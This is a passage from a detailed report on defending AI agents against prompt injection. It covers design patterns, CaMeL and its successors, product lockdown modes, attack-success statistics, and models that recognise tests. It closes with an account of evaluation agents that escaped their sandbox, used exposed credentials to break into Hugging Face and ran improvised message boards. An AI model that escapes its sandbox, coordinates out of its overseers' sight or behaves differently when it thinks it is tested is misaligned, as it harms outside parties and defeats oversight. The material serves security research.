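The company assistant has all three properties. The company could remove A by admitting email only from trusted senders, but the assistant would then miss messages from new suppliers. It can't remove B, because the task requires access to the mailbox and the contract. The best option is to restrict C by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients, such as the warehouse, unless a person has checked the draft. The rule forbids an assistant that answers strangers' emails overnight with nobody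 checking. Meta concedes that some uses in high demand, such as background work, don't fit the rule well.

Because the rule applies to one session at a time, the company has to count the assistant's memory under property A, in case an earlier email left a false note there. Meta also says the rule doesn't prevent false information in answers or help when a user confirms an action without reading it.

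### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose stricter designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns for achieving this.

| Pattern | What it forbids | Work it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Showing the model the results of its actions | Tasks that require reading what a search finds |
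| Plan then execute | Letting fetched text change the list of actions | Tasks whose next step depends on a document |
| Map-reduce | Letting a model that reads one document affect the treatment of the others | Tasks that need free-form comparison of documents |
| Dual model | Showing untrusted text to the model that has tools | Tasks in which the planning model has to interpret that text |
| Code then execute | Letting fetched text change a program written in advance | Tasks that nobody can program before seeing the data |
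| Context minimisation | Keeping the user's prompt in the context when the model writes its reply | Replies that depend on the user's exact wording |

Suppose a user asks an assistant to collect this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and can answer only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can still be wrongly included, but it can't affect any other file.

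Plan-then-execute is less strict. If a user asks the assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, the assistant fixes two steps in advance, reading the calendar and emailing the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can still change the text of the email.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness by planning in advance, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on untrusted data. This seems optimistic for office work, where employees may well want the assistant to act on a supplier's request.

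### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others published in March 2025, combines a plan written as code with two separate models. It also labels data to show where it came from and who may read it. For the late delivery, it would work roughly as follows.

1. A privileged model receives the employee's request but no outside text. It writes a short program that finds the supplier's email, extracts the new date, compares it with the contract and messages the warehouse.
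2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date. The privileged model never sees the email, and the program handles the date as a variable.
4. The interpreter copies the email's label to the date, and gives the comparison the combined labels of the email and the contract.
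5. Before the message goes out, a policy checks the labels on its text and recipient. If the check fails, the interpreter blocks the message.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the usual rule for combining labels. If z comes from x and y, then

ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y,

where ⊔ means the least restrictive label that respects both. Anything that comes partly from untrusted data is therefore untrusted. For confidentiality, the permitted readers of z are those who may read both x and y. If the employee, purchasing and the warehouse may read the email, and the employee, the lawyers and the warehouse may read the contract, only the employee and the warehouse may read the comparison. A policy based on confidentiality would let the message go to the warehouse. A stricter policy that also required trusted content would block it, because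 the date came from outside.

If a stranger's email deceives the quarantined model, the model can return a wrong date, but it can't send the contract out because it has no tools and the program contains no step that does so.

The labels matter more if the employee asks the assistant to send the contract to an address given in the supplier's latest email. The program then already sends the contract, and an attacker posing as the supplier could provide the address. The policy can block the message because the address is untrusted and its owner isn't a permitted reader of the contract. The same policy may also block a legitimate request where the address is genuine.

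*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) estimates how often each protection matters, using 144 pairs of tasks and attacks from the banking section of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. In 97 pairs, the attack needed a step that a plan for the user's task would never contain. In the other 47, the plan could contain everything the attack needed, so the defence depended on the labels and policies.

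CaMeL is meant to ensure that no tool call breaks the policy, whatever the fetched text says. This depends on correct labels, policies and software, and on a trustworthy user, planning model and set of tools. Several problems remain even when these assumptions hold:

- A false fact, such as a wrong delivery date, can travel inside permitted data.
- The employee may paste hostile text into the request, where the privileged model treats it as trusted.
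- The model may misunderstand the task with no attacker involved.

The software itself may also contain errors. CaMeL came without a formal proof, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in its tracking that could leak secrets. They built an alternative and had a computer check the proof of its security properties.

### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark in its original evaluation, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025). *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the benchmark's attacks.

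When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but completed 37.5% of tasks. Without the policy checks, it completed 67% with one model and 71% with the other, and 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. So the fixed plan and the separation of the two models, together with the models' own resistance, stopped over 99% of these attacks. The policy checks stopped the rest but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half.

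Researchers have since tried several ways to reduce this drawback. Prudentia, by Kolluri and colleagues at Microsoft, builds on FIDES, an earlier Microsoft design similar to CaMeL. Prudentia tells the planning model what the policies are, so that the model can look for steps that comply. It can also ask the user to endorse a document as trustworthy. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

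Randori, an agent by Garby and colleagues, lets the planning model decide which data to trust before it sees any outside text. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a system that can apply rules to the origin of individual actions and their arguments. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, in which the agent writes programs in a language whose type checker rejects forbidden operations before they run. Further checks follow the data at run time.

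| System and AgentDojo test | Completed without policies | Completed with policies |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, banking | 67–71% | 37.5% |
| Randori, banking | Not reported | 65–75% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 83.7%, with a simpler filter on tools | 33.2% |
| FORGE with its own policy | 83.7%, with the same filter | 62.5% |
| ELBA, Slack messaging, under attack | 67–76% | 40–48% |

Prudentia is missing from the table because its main comparison is with other protected systems. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

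The loss of usefulness has therefore shrunk but not disappeared. Comparisons between the figures are only rough because the studies used different models and tasks, and the banking section has just 16 user tasks.

The ELBA study also tested the guarantee by simulating an injection that always works. Zhou and colleagues altered the system so that a model reading hostile text received that text as its instructions. All 735 attacks failed against each of four models with policies on, whereas up to 42% succeeded with policies off. The policies also reduced the number of tasks the models completed under attack by 33% to 44%.

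Randori completes more tasks but is slightly less secure. Attacks succeeded in two of its 1,296 attacked runs, both on a task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill by following instructions in a file, which the attacker had replaced. Labels can't prevent this, because genuine and false payment requests in the same file have the same origin. If Randori can't trust outside data, it blocks the attack but also can't pay genuine bills from files.

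Much of the remaining loss comes from "label creep". Nobody can yet track exactly which parts of a model's context affected its answer, so a cautious system gives the answer the labels of everything in the context. One untrusted email can then restrict all later work in the conversation. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected a tool call and removes the labels that came from the others. In its test, a strict policy still blocked all 34 attack calls, but that result depends partly on an estimate, which a future attack might distort. *APPA* (2026) instead searches for a permitted way to continue when a check blocks an action.

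### Restricted modes in products

Commercial products mostly use simpler limits. Of 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues reviewed in April 2026, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, 15 asked for approval during a task and 14 supported written policies. None offered users trust labels. In Chrome, a feature called Agent Origin Sets restricts which websites the browser's agent can read or change.

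ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode switches off many features that could send data out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented it in February for organisations with high security needs, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. The mode disables agent mode and deep research, and limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request can carry private data to an attacker's site. OpenAI says most users don't need it.

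OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, describes the gaps that remain. Hostile text in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. In company workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps remain available, and data could still leak through any of them. The mode also does not affect network access in Codex. For the company assistant, a mode like this would block most ways of stealing the contract, but the employee might have to message the warehouse personally.

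### When strict limits are worth their cost

The main argument for strict limits is that they don't require anyone to predict the wording of an attack. A model that resists standard attacks may still need these limits. In the ELBA study, all the models resisted all 105 standard AgentDojo attacks even without policies, but Zhou and colleagues point out that an automated attacker built by OpenAI consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

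Limits can also reduce how often an agent asks for approval. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals an agent needed across AgentDojo's tasks. With o3-mini, the average was 48.2 when the agent asked before every consequential action. Asking only when an action failed a label check reduced this to 32.4 with no loss in completed tasks, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8. People who see fewer requests may read them more carefully, although the study assumed that users would judge every request correctly.

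Writing the policies is harder. Wang and colleagues cite a system that used a model to generate security rules but produced only 71% of the rules it needed. Many products instead accept policies in ordinary language and rely on the agent's own model to follow them, so an injection that fools the model can defeat the policy too. Permissions set in advance may also not fit later situations, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026).

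Open-ended work is the hardest case. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a coding agent may need to follow instructions in outside documentation. A strict rule against acting on untrusted text would prevent this. The developer can loosen the rule, but each exception gives an attacker another opportunity.

Strict limits therefore suit predictable tasks and actions that are hard to undo. The company could let its assistant read and summarise email freely, accepting an occasional wrong date, while software blocks it from sending any contract without approval. This would work poorly for a sales team that sends contracts to new customers all day, because its staff would soon face the same stream of approval requests that Anthropic's testers clicked through.

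## How security evaluations measure resistance to attack

A company that lets its assistant send contracts without approval is relying on attackers rarely fooling the model. A security evaluation helps it estimate how often they would succeed. Testers attack the system under stated conditions and calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker achieved a stated goal.

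### What a test has to specify

The same assistant can have many different attack success rates, because the result depends on at least six choices.

| Choice | Example for the company assistant | Effect of choosing differently |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A stranger with no knowledge of the model | Someone who has practised on the same model will do better |
| Access | Sending email to employees | Someone who can edit shared files has more ways in |
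| Goal | Getting a contract sent to an outside address | Getting a wrong date into a summary is probably easier |
| Number of attempts | 15 emails | More emails give more chances |
| Safeguards | Detector on, no human approval | With the detector off, the result depends on the model alone |
| Counting rule | A success is a contract that leaves the company | Requiring that the employee notices nothing lowers the rate |

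Readers can easily overlook how an evaluation defines a successful attack. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a public competition in which an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and also concealed it from the user. Under this rule, an assistant that sent a user's contract to a stranger and then told the user would have counted as resisting the attack, even though the contract had leaked.

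Testers can also calculate the attack success rate as a share of either attempts or scenarios. If an attacker makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios and succeeds exactly once in each, the rate is 0.5% by attempts and 100% by scenarios. The rate by attempts is more relevant to a company that expects an occasional malicious email, and the rate by scenarios to one facing an attacker who keeps trying. Neither rate is enough to predict how often the company's contracts will be stolen, because that also depends on how many people try to steal them.

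### Fixed benchmarks, adaptive attackers and human testers

Many later tests of prompt injection follow the pattern of AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and others published in 2024. An agent works in one of four simulated settings: an office, a Slack workspace, a bank or a travel service. AgentDojo pairs every user task in a setting with every attacker's goal there, which makes 629 pairs from 97 user tasks. Ordinary programs check what the agent did, and the benchmark reports three results:

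- the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it
- the share that it completes during an attack
- the attack success rate.

The first two are there because an agent that does nothing at all would have a perfect attack success rate of 0%.

Researchers can no longer learn much about the best models from AgentDojo's standard attacks. Even without extra protection, these models resisted all the standard attacks in the ELBA study. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that its Claude models had "saturated most public benchmarks", meaning they scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. AgentDojo is still useful for measuring how many tasks a defence prevents an agent from completing, which is how researchers have compared CaMeL with its successors. TinyFish objects that AgentDojo's measures don't capture what happens when a real adversary studies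 a defence and finds a way around it. That is true of the standard attacks, but researchers can add their own.

A fixed benchmark like this gives every model the same attacks, so testers can easily repeat it and compare the results, but the attacks don't adapt to the model or its defences. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the attack after seeing what fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that only adaptive tests evaluate a defence fairly. Most of the 12 published defences it examined failed against adaptive attackers.

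The adaptive attacker may be software, such as Gray Swan's tool Shade, which combines automated search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and ideas from human testers. The attacker may also be a person, in which case the test is called human red teaming. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Gray Swan competition, in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios over three weeks, for $40,000 in prizes. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31 attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants kept breaking models at a roughly constant rate until the end, so they had not run out of working attacks after three weeks.

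In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report, usually in a live product. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic ran a week-long bounty in which testers tried to break a model live. Bounties are useful for finding attacks the staff had not thought of, but they are a poor way to compare models because one bounty may attract more skilled or persistent people than another.

### Why fifteen attempts are not fifteen times one

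Gray Swan has built a fixed benchmark out of attacks from its competitions, with help from several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The early 2026 version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The organisers chose the attacks because they worked on several models. The scenarios involve harm that is hard to reverse, such as stealing private data, destroying files or sending money. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which reports the company's tests of that model, includes benchmark results for Anthropic's own models and some of its rivals' models.

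| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Expected within 15 if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The last column comes from a standard formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

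P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For Opus 5, this is 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%. All three published figures are lower than the formula predicts.

Rounding is part of the reason. A published rate of 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, and the formula then gives between 2.2% and 3.7%. The published 2.0% is just below that range. For Opus 4.8, the same calculation gives between 6.5% and 7.9%, so rounding can't account for the published 5.5%.

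The other reason is that the attempts are not independent, since some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a model is completely safe in 27 of 28 scenarios, and each attempt in the remaining one has a 5.6% chance of success, so the average success rate across all 28 is 0.2%. With fifteen attempts at each scenario, the attacker has a 58% chance of succeeding at least once in the weak scenario and no chance in the others. The average is then 2.1%, close to what Anthropic reported. The real distribution of successes may be less extreme, but whenever scenarios differ in difficulty, some repeated attempts go to scenarios the attacker has already broken and others to scenarios that hardly ever break. Attacks in a fixed set also resemble one another, so a model that resists one will probably resist its near copies.

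Attacks are more likely to succeed when attackers can make more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, in which strong attacks against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%, so the gap widened as attempts increased.

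A real attacker could also do better than the formula predicts, because someone who learns from each failure may write a fifteenth email that is much more convincing than the first. The attacks in a fixed benchmark don't improve in this way. The formula is therefore useful for checking published numbers, but it predicts poorly what a determined attacker will achieve.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, took the results as a sign that developers are getting much better at blocking prompt injection in specific cases, though they can't prevent it in general. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 supports this, at least for attacks like those in the set.

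### The same model in different settings

The success rate of attacks on a model can vary widely with the kind of work the model is doing. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, by looking at the screen and clicking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

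The two higher figures correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number Anthropic uses in its later tests of graphical interfaces. If Opus 4.6 also faced 14, the safeguards protected three more scenarios, and each scenario accounted for about seven percentage points. Three scenarios would also have withstood all 200 attempts without safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of succeeding, hardly any scenario would have withstood 30.

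The success of jailbreaks also depends on whether the attacker can keep trying. *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco (Conley and Chang, 2026), found that models rank differently when the attacker can continue a conversation than when they can send only one message. VentureBeat cites a test by the company Promptfoo in which the jailbreak success rate against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over several turns.

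Anthropic published newer results in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. By then, Gray Swan had expanded its benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts, the lowest rates of any model tested. The 15-attempt rate was 4.1% when the agent used graphical interfaces, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it used other tools.

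With the rounded rate of 0.1%, the formula predicts 1.5% within 15 attempts, compared with the published 1.0%. The difference comes from rounding. The card's raw counts are five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and with that rate the formula predicts 1.0%. Because there were only five successes, the true rate is uncertain. If the runs were independent, it could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16%.

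Anthropic also reports tests with attackers that had adapted to Claude models. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded. The extra safeguards are probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In the browser test, the safeguards also include auto mode's classifier.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 with extra safeguards | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with extra safeguards |
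|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker (40 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) |
| Coding, stronger attacker (40 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Graphical interface (14 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | 0.07% (2) | 0.07% (2) | 0.18% (1) | 0.18% (1) |
| Browser (110 scenarios, 10 attempts each) | 2.64% (10) | 0% (0) | 2.09% (7) | 0% (0) |

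Coding was one of the safest settings in the fixed benchmark but is by far the most dangerous in this evaluation. Graphical interfaces ranked as more dangerous in the fixed benchmark than they do here. These reversals probably come from the attackers rather than the settings, since Gray Swan trained its new coding attacker for longer and on a wider range of attacks. Neither result therefore shows whether coding agents are safer than agents that use graphical interfaces.

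The probes made a single attempt by the stronger attacker about five times less likely to succeed against Opus 5, cutting the success rate from 90.93% to 18.21%. But even with the probes, the attacker broke all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts.

Anthropic calls this a "highly permissive threat model". Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios that it then attacked. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and risks detection with every attempt. These differences are a fair reason not to treat 90.93% as the danger to an ordinary customer. They matter less for a popular product with standard settings, because an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it unobserved.

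The browser results look best, with no successes in 1,100 attempts against either model in auto mode. Even if those attempts were independent, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.27% at the 95% confidence level. Since each scenario was attempted ten times, it may be safer to count scenarios, and zero successes in 110 scenarios is compatible with a rate of up to 2.7%. The testers had also developed these attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and reused them, so the attacks were not adapted to the models in the table.

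### A different ranking from PromptArmor

Claude models beat all their rivals in Anthropic's tests on the Gray Swan benchmark, but not on PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from November 2026. PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic professional work, and added attacks based on ones its researchers had discovered. In one task, the agent has to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. The attackers' goals include stealing data and installing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

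| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The original 21 models, which did not include Gemini 4 Carbon, averaged 34.9%. A few very weak models raise this average, so it is a poor estimate of how the strongest models performed.

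The margins are 95% confidence intervals. If PromptArmor repeated the test many times with new cases of the same kind, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. For Fable 5.2, the interval runs from 5.8% to 14.2%. The published scores are consistent with 210 results per model, which would mean five successful attacks against Gemini 4 Carbon and 21 against Fable 5.2.

The margin for the difference between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 differ by 2.4 points, with a combined margin of about 5.7, so chance could easily have put them in this order. With a combined margin of 4.7, the 7.6-point difference between Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 is hard to explain by chance. PromptArmor labels its results k = 5, which may mean that the 210 results are five attempts at each of 42 cases. If so, the results are not independent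 and the true margins are wider. Margins of this type do not account for the choice of attacks, which could affect the results more than chance does.

Much of the disagreement with Anthropic's ranking comes from the choice of models. The results that Anthropic discussed in July and September don't include the Gemini 4 models that lead PromptArmor's table. The strongest non-Claude models in those results were Muse Spark and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Both companies' results put Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the gap is smaller in PromptArmor's test. GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as vulnerable as Opus 5 in Anthropic's July results and about three times as vulnerable in PromptArmor's.

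Differences in method could explain both the smaller gap and the higher rate for Opus 5. PromptArmor used long office tasks and ran every model at medium effort, while Anthropic reports results with extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it acts. Thinking made a large difference in some of Anthropic's tests. For example, the stronger coding attacker succeeded in 40.30% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 without thinking and 19.47% with it.

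The two sets of attacks also have different sources, and neither is a sample of what criminals send. Gray Swan kept attacks that worked on several models. PromptArmor advertises its attacks' high success rates against leading models as an advantage of its benchmark, so it has a reason to prefer attacks that work.

PromptArmor sells security services to companies that use AI, so it benefits if models look vulnerable, while Anthropic benefits if Claude looks safe. These interests might explain why PromptArmor's scores are higher overall, but not why it would favour Google's models over Anthropic's. The order at the top of its table is therefore more credible than the general level of its scores.

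### How far the scores can be trusted

Fixed sets of attacks go out of date. Anthropic reported results on an older Gray Swan benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, until mid-2026, then dropped it because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. The replacement has already gained more scenarios and newer attacks. Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% on the version in the July card and 4.8% on the enlarged version in September, but Anthropic had also changed which safeguards were on.

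Gray Swan regularly holds new competitions and revises its benchmarks, so scores from different versions are not comparable. For example, Opus 5 scored 2.0% on the July version and Fable 5 scored 6.5% on the September version. A customer who compared those scores would greatly overestimate the difference between the models, because Opus 5 scored 4.8% on the September version.

New attacks also bias a benchmark against the models used in the competition that produced them, because participants tailor their attacks to those models. Anthropic warned in July that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro was not directly comparable for this reason, and by September it had left out all models that participants had targeted. This makes the comparison fairer, but every remaining model now faces attacks that were developed against other models. A low score shows that those attacks don't transfer well to the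 model, but an attacker who works on it directly may find new ones.

### Vendors and their own tests

Developers publish most of the detailed results about their own models, and they choose which tests to run and report. Several facts weigh against dismissing Anthropic's figures on these grounds. Gray Swan ran the September benchmark, and the paper on its competition has authors from OpenAI, Meta and the British and American government institutes as well as Anthropic. The September card also includes results unfavourable to Anthropic's newest model, such as Fable 5.1's 9.26% in coding, compared with 0.3% for the older and cheaper Sonnet 5.

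But outside involvement doesn't prevent errors. Gray Swan found that some of the runs it had labelled "without thinking" for earlier cards had used thinking, because the default behaviour of Anthropic's API had changed. Anthropic corrected the figures in September. A company that relied on the original figures would have had no way to notice the error.

Other developers disclose less, which makes independent comparison harder. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI gave a single robustness score for GPT-5.5, 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. If the score is the share of known attacks that the model resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Google and Meta published no such figure in their model cards. VentureBeat rightly warns against comparing OpenAI's 0.963 with Anthropic's 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in a browser, because the first measures resistance on one type of task and the second measures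 successful attacks on another, with different attackers.

According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the less capable Opus 4.8.

### Which safeguards were on, and which model answered

Anthropic tested Claude on the Gray Swan benchmark without the probes it uses to protect against prompt injection. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include similar protection. If they do, the comparison understates Claude's lead over the underlying models. The comparison also doesn't establish which finished product is safest, because Anthropic's products normally run with the probes on.

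In the September tests, Anthropic left its misuse classifiers on, so some flagged requests went to an older model, as they do for customers. On the Gray Swan benchmark, this happened in 23% of runs and made no clear difference to the success rate. In the coding test with the original attacker, the older model, Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, so the 9.26% attack success rate for Fable 5.1 almost entirely reflects Opus 4.8.

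No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself in that test, or in the 2,826 it answered itself against the stronger attacker. This is encouraging, but the classifier controlled which requests reached Fable 5.1 and may have diverted the most dangerous ones. A fair test of the model alone would send it all 8,000 attempts with the classifier off.

The combined figure is the relevant one for customers, because they get whichever model answers. In July, before Anthropic included these handovers in its coding test, the original attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5. In September the rate was 2.68%, and Opus 4.8 had answered 57% of the requests. A safeguard against misuse by customers had probably made the product easier for outsiders to hijack, which a test of the model alone would have missed. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

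### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and there is some evidence that recent models often do recognise this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) examines the company's automated checks on Claude Mythos 5.2 for undesirable behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state, and another model scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect what it did. The score was 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. The essay criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how treating the situation as a test changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

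The problem may be smaller in tests of prompt injection, which those checks did not cover. A model that becomes suspicious because an email contains a strange instruction has noticed the attack, and the same suspicion would protect a real user. But a model might be careful only when it sees other signs of a test, such as an invented company with only six emails in its mailbox. It would then score well in the test and do worse in a real office. The score could also be too low, if a model follows a harmful instruction because it has worked out that the money and the files aren't real.

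Testers could measure how a mailbox's realism affects an attack's success rate by placing the same attack in several versions of the mailbox, from an obviously artificial one to a copy of a real employee's. The realistic versions would cost more to build and need real private email or a very good imitation.

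## What evaluations add to detection and mitigation

An evaluation can show that hostile emails often fool an assistant, but it doesn't stop them. Mitigations make attacks less likely to succeed or limit their damage, and detection lets a company notice an attack and respond. The argument for combining all three is that nobody knows how strong a mitigation is until somebody tests it, and a test covers only some of the possible attacks. Detection in everyday use can catch attacks that the test missed, and the company can use those to build its next test.

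Mitigations that work by design still need testing, because they may not be switched on. Parameterised queries, for example, stop SQL injection by design, but only where they are used. In 2026 Anthropic relied on a very simple protection, which was that its test network had no internet access. The network did have access, and as a result Anthropic's models broke into real companies.

Testers can sometimes check every case, such as when an assistant has only five possible actions. But they can't check every email it might read, and rare failures are easy to miss. Anthropic first found its break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. Four of the six came from a single scenario, so the choice of scenarios matters as well as the number of runs.

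Detection can catch attacks that tests missed, but often it doesn't. An attack like EchoLeak resembles an assistant's normal work, and an alert is useless if the person who receives it decides it isn't serious. Detectors also need testing as much as any other protection.

Finally, a test built from a known attack mainly measures protection against that attack. A developer can train a model until it passes and still know little about how it will handle a new attack. Varying the attack and keeping some versions out of training reduces this problem. Even so, real incidents reveal gaps that testers had not thought of and that are hard to find any other way.

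### When two layers fail together

Suppose 2% of hostile emails fool a company's assistant, and its detector misses 10% of hostile emails. Let F mean that an email fools the model and M that the detector misses it. The share of emails that get past both is

P(F and M) = P(F) × P(M | F),

where P(M | F) is the detector's miss rate on the emails that fool the model. If the two failures are independent, this is the usual 10%, and the joint failure rate is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%. If every email that fools the model also gets past the detector, P(M | F) is 1 and the joint rate is 2%. The company would then be no safer with the detector than without it.

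More generally, if p and q are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures, the joint rate is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)) = 0.002 + 0.042ρ.

A correlation of just 0.1 triples the joint failure rate, from 0.2% to 0.62%. The table shows what this means for 10,000 hostile emails.

| Relationship between the failures | Fool the model | Get past the detector | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
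| Never occur together | 200 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Independent | 200 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 200 | 1,000 | 62 |
| Detector misses everything that fools the model | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |

Separate tests of the model and the detector would give the same two numbers in every row, so only a test of the combined system can show which row is right. A simple version is to run the detector on the 200 emails that fooled the model and count how many it misses. That count may still be too low, because an attacker who knows about both layers will look for emails that defeat both. The test should therefore include an adaptive attacker who targets the whole system.

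Both layers are likely to fail together when they rely on the same information. Anthropic found an example when it tested its monitors on records of its 2026 break-ins. One kind of monitor reads a model's written reasoning after the event. It missed the most worrying break-in because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to the same conclusion. It caught the others. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably.

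### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was evaluating had broken into Hugging Face. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well they can find and exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

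The agents had no direct internet access. They could install software only through an internal service, and they found a previously unknown flaw in it that let them reach the internet. They then used passwords and keys that other people had left exposed online, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents also downloaded four private code repositories. They used four accounts on other services during the same incident.

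Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first, with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, and on 20 July the two companies found they were investigating the same stolen credentials. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not know about the breach for a week.

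OpenAI had received several earlier warnings:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board, which agents had set up inside the software service.
- **27 June:** An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
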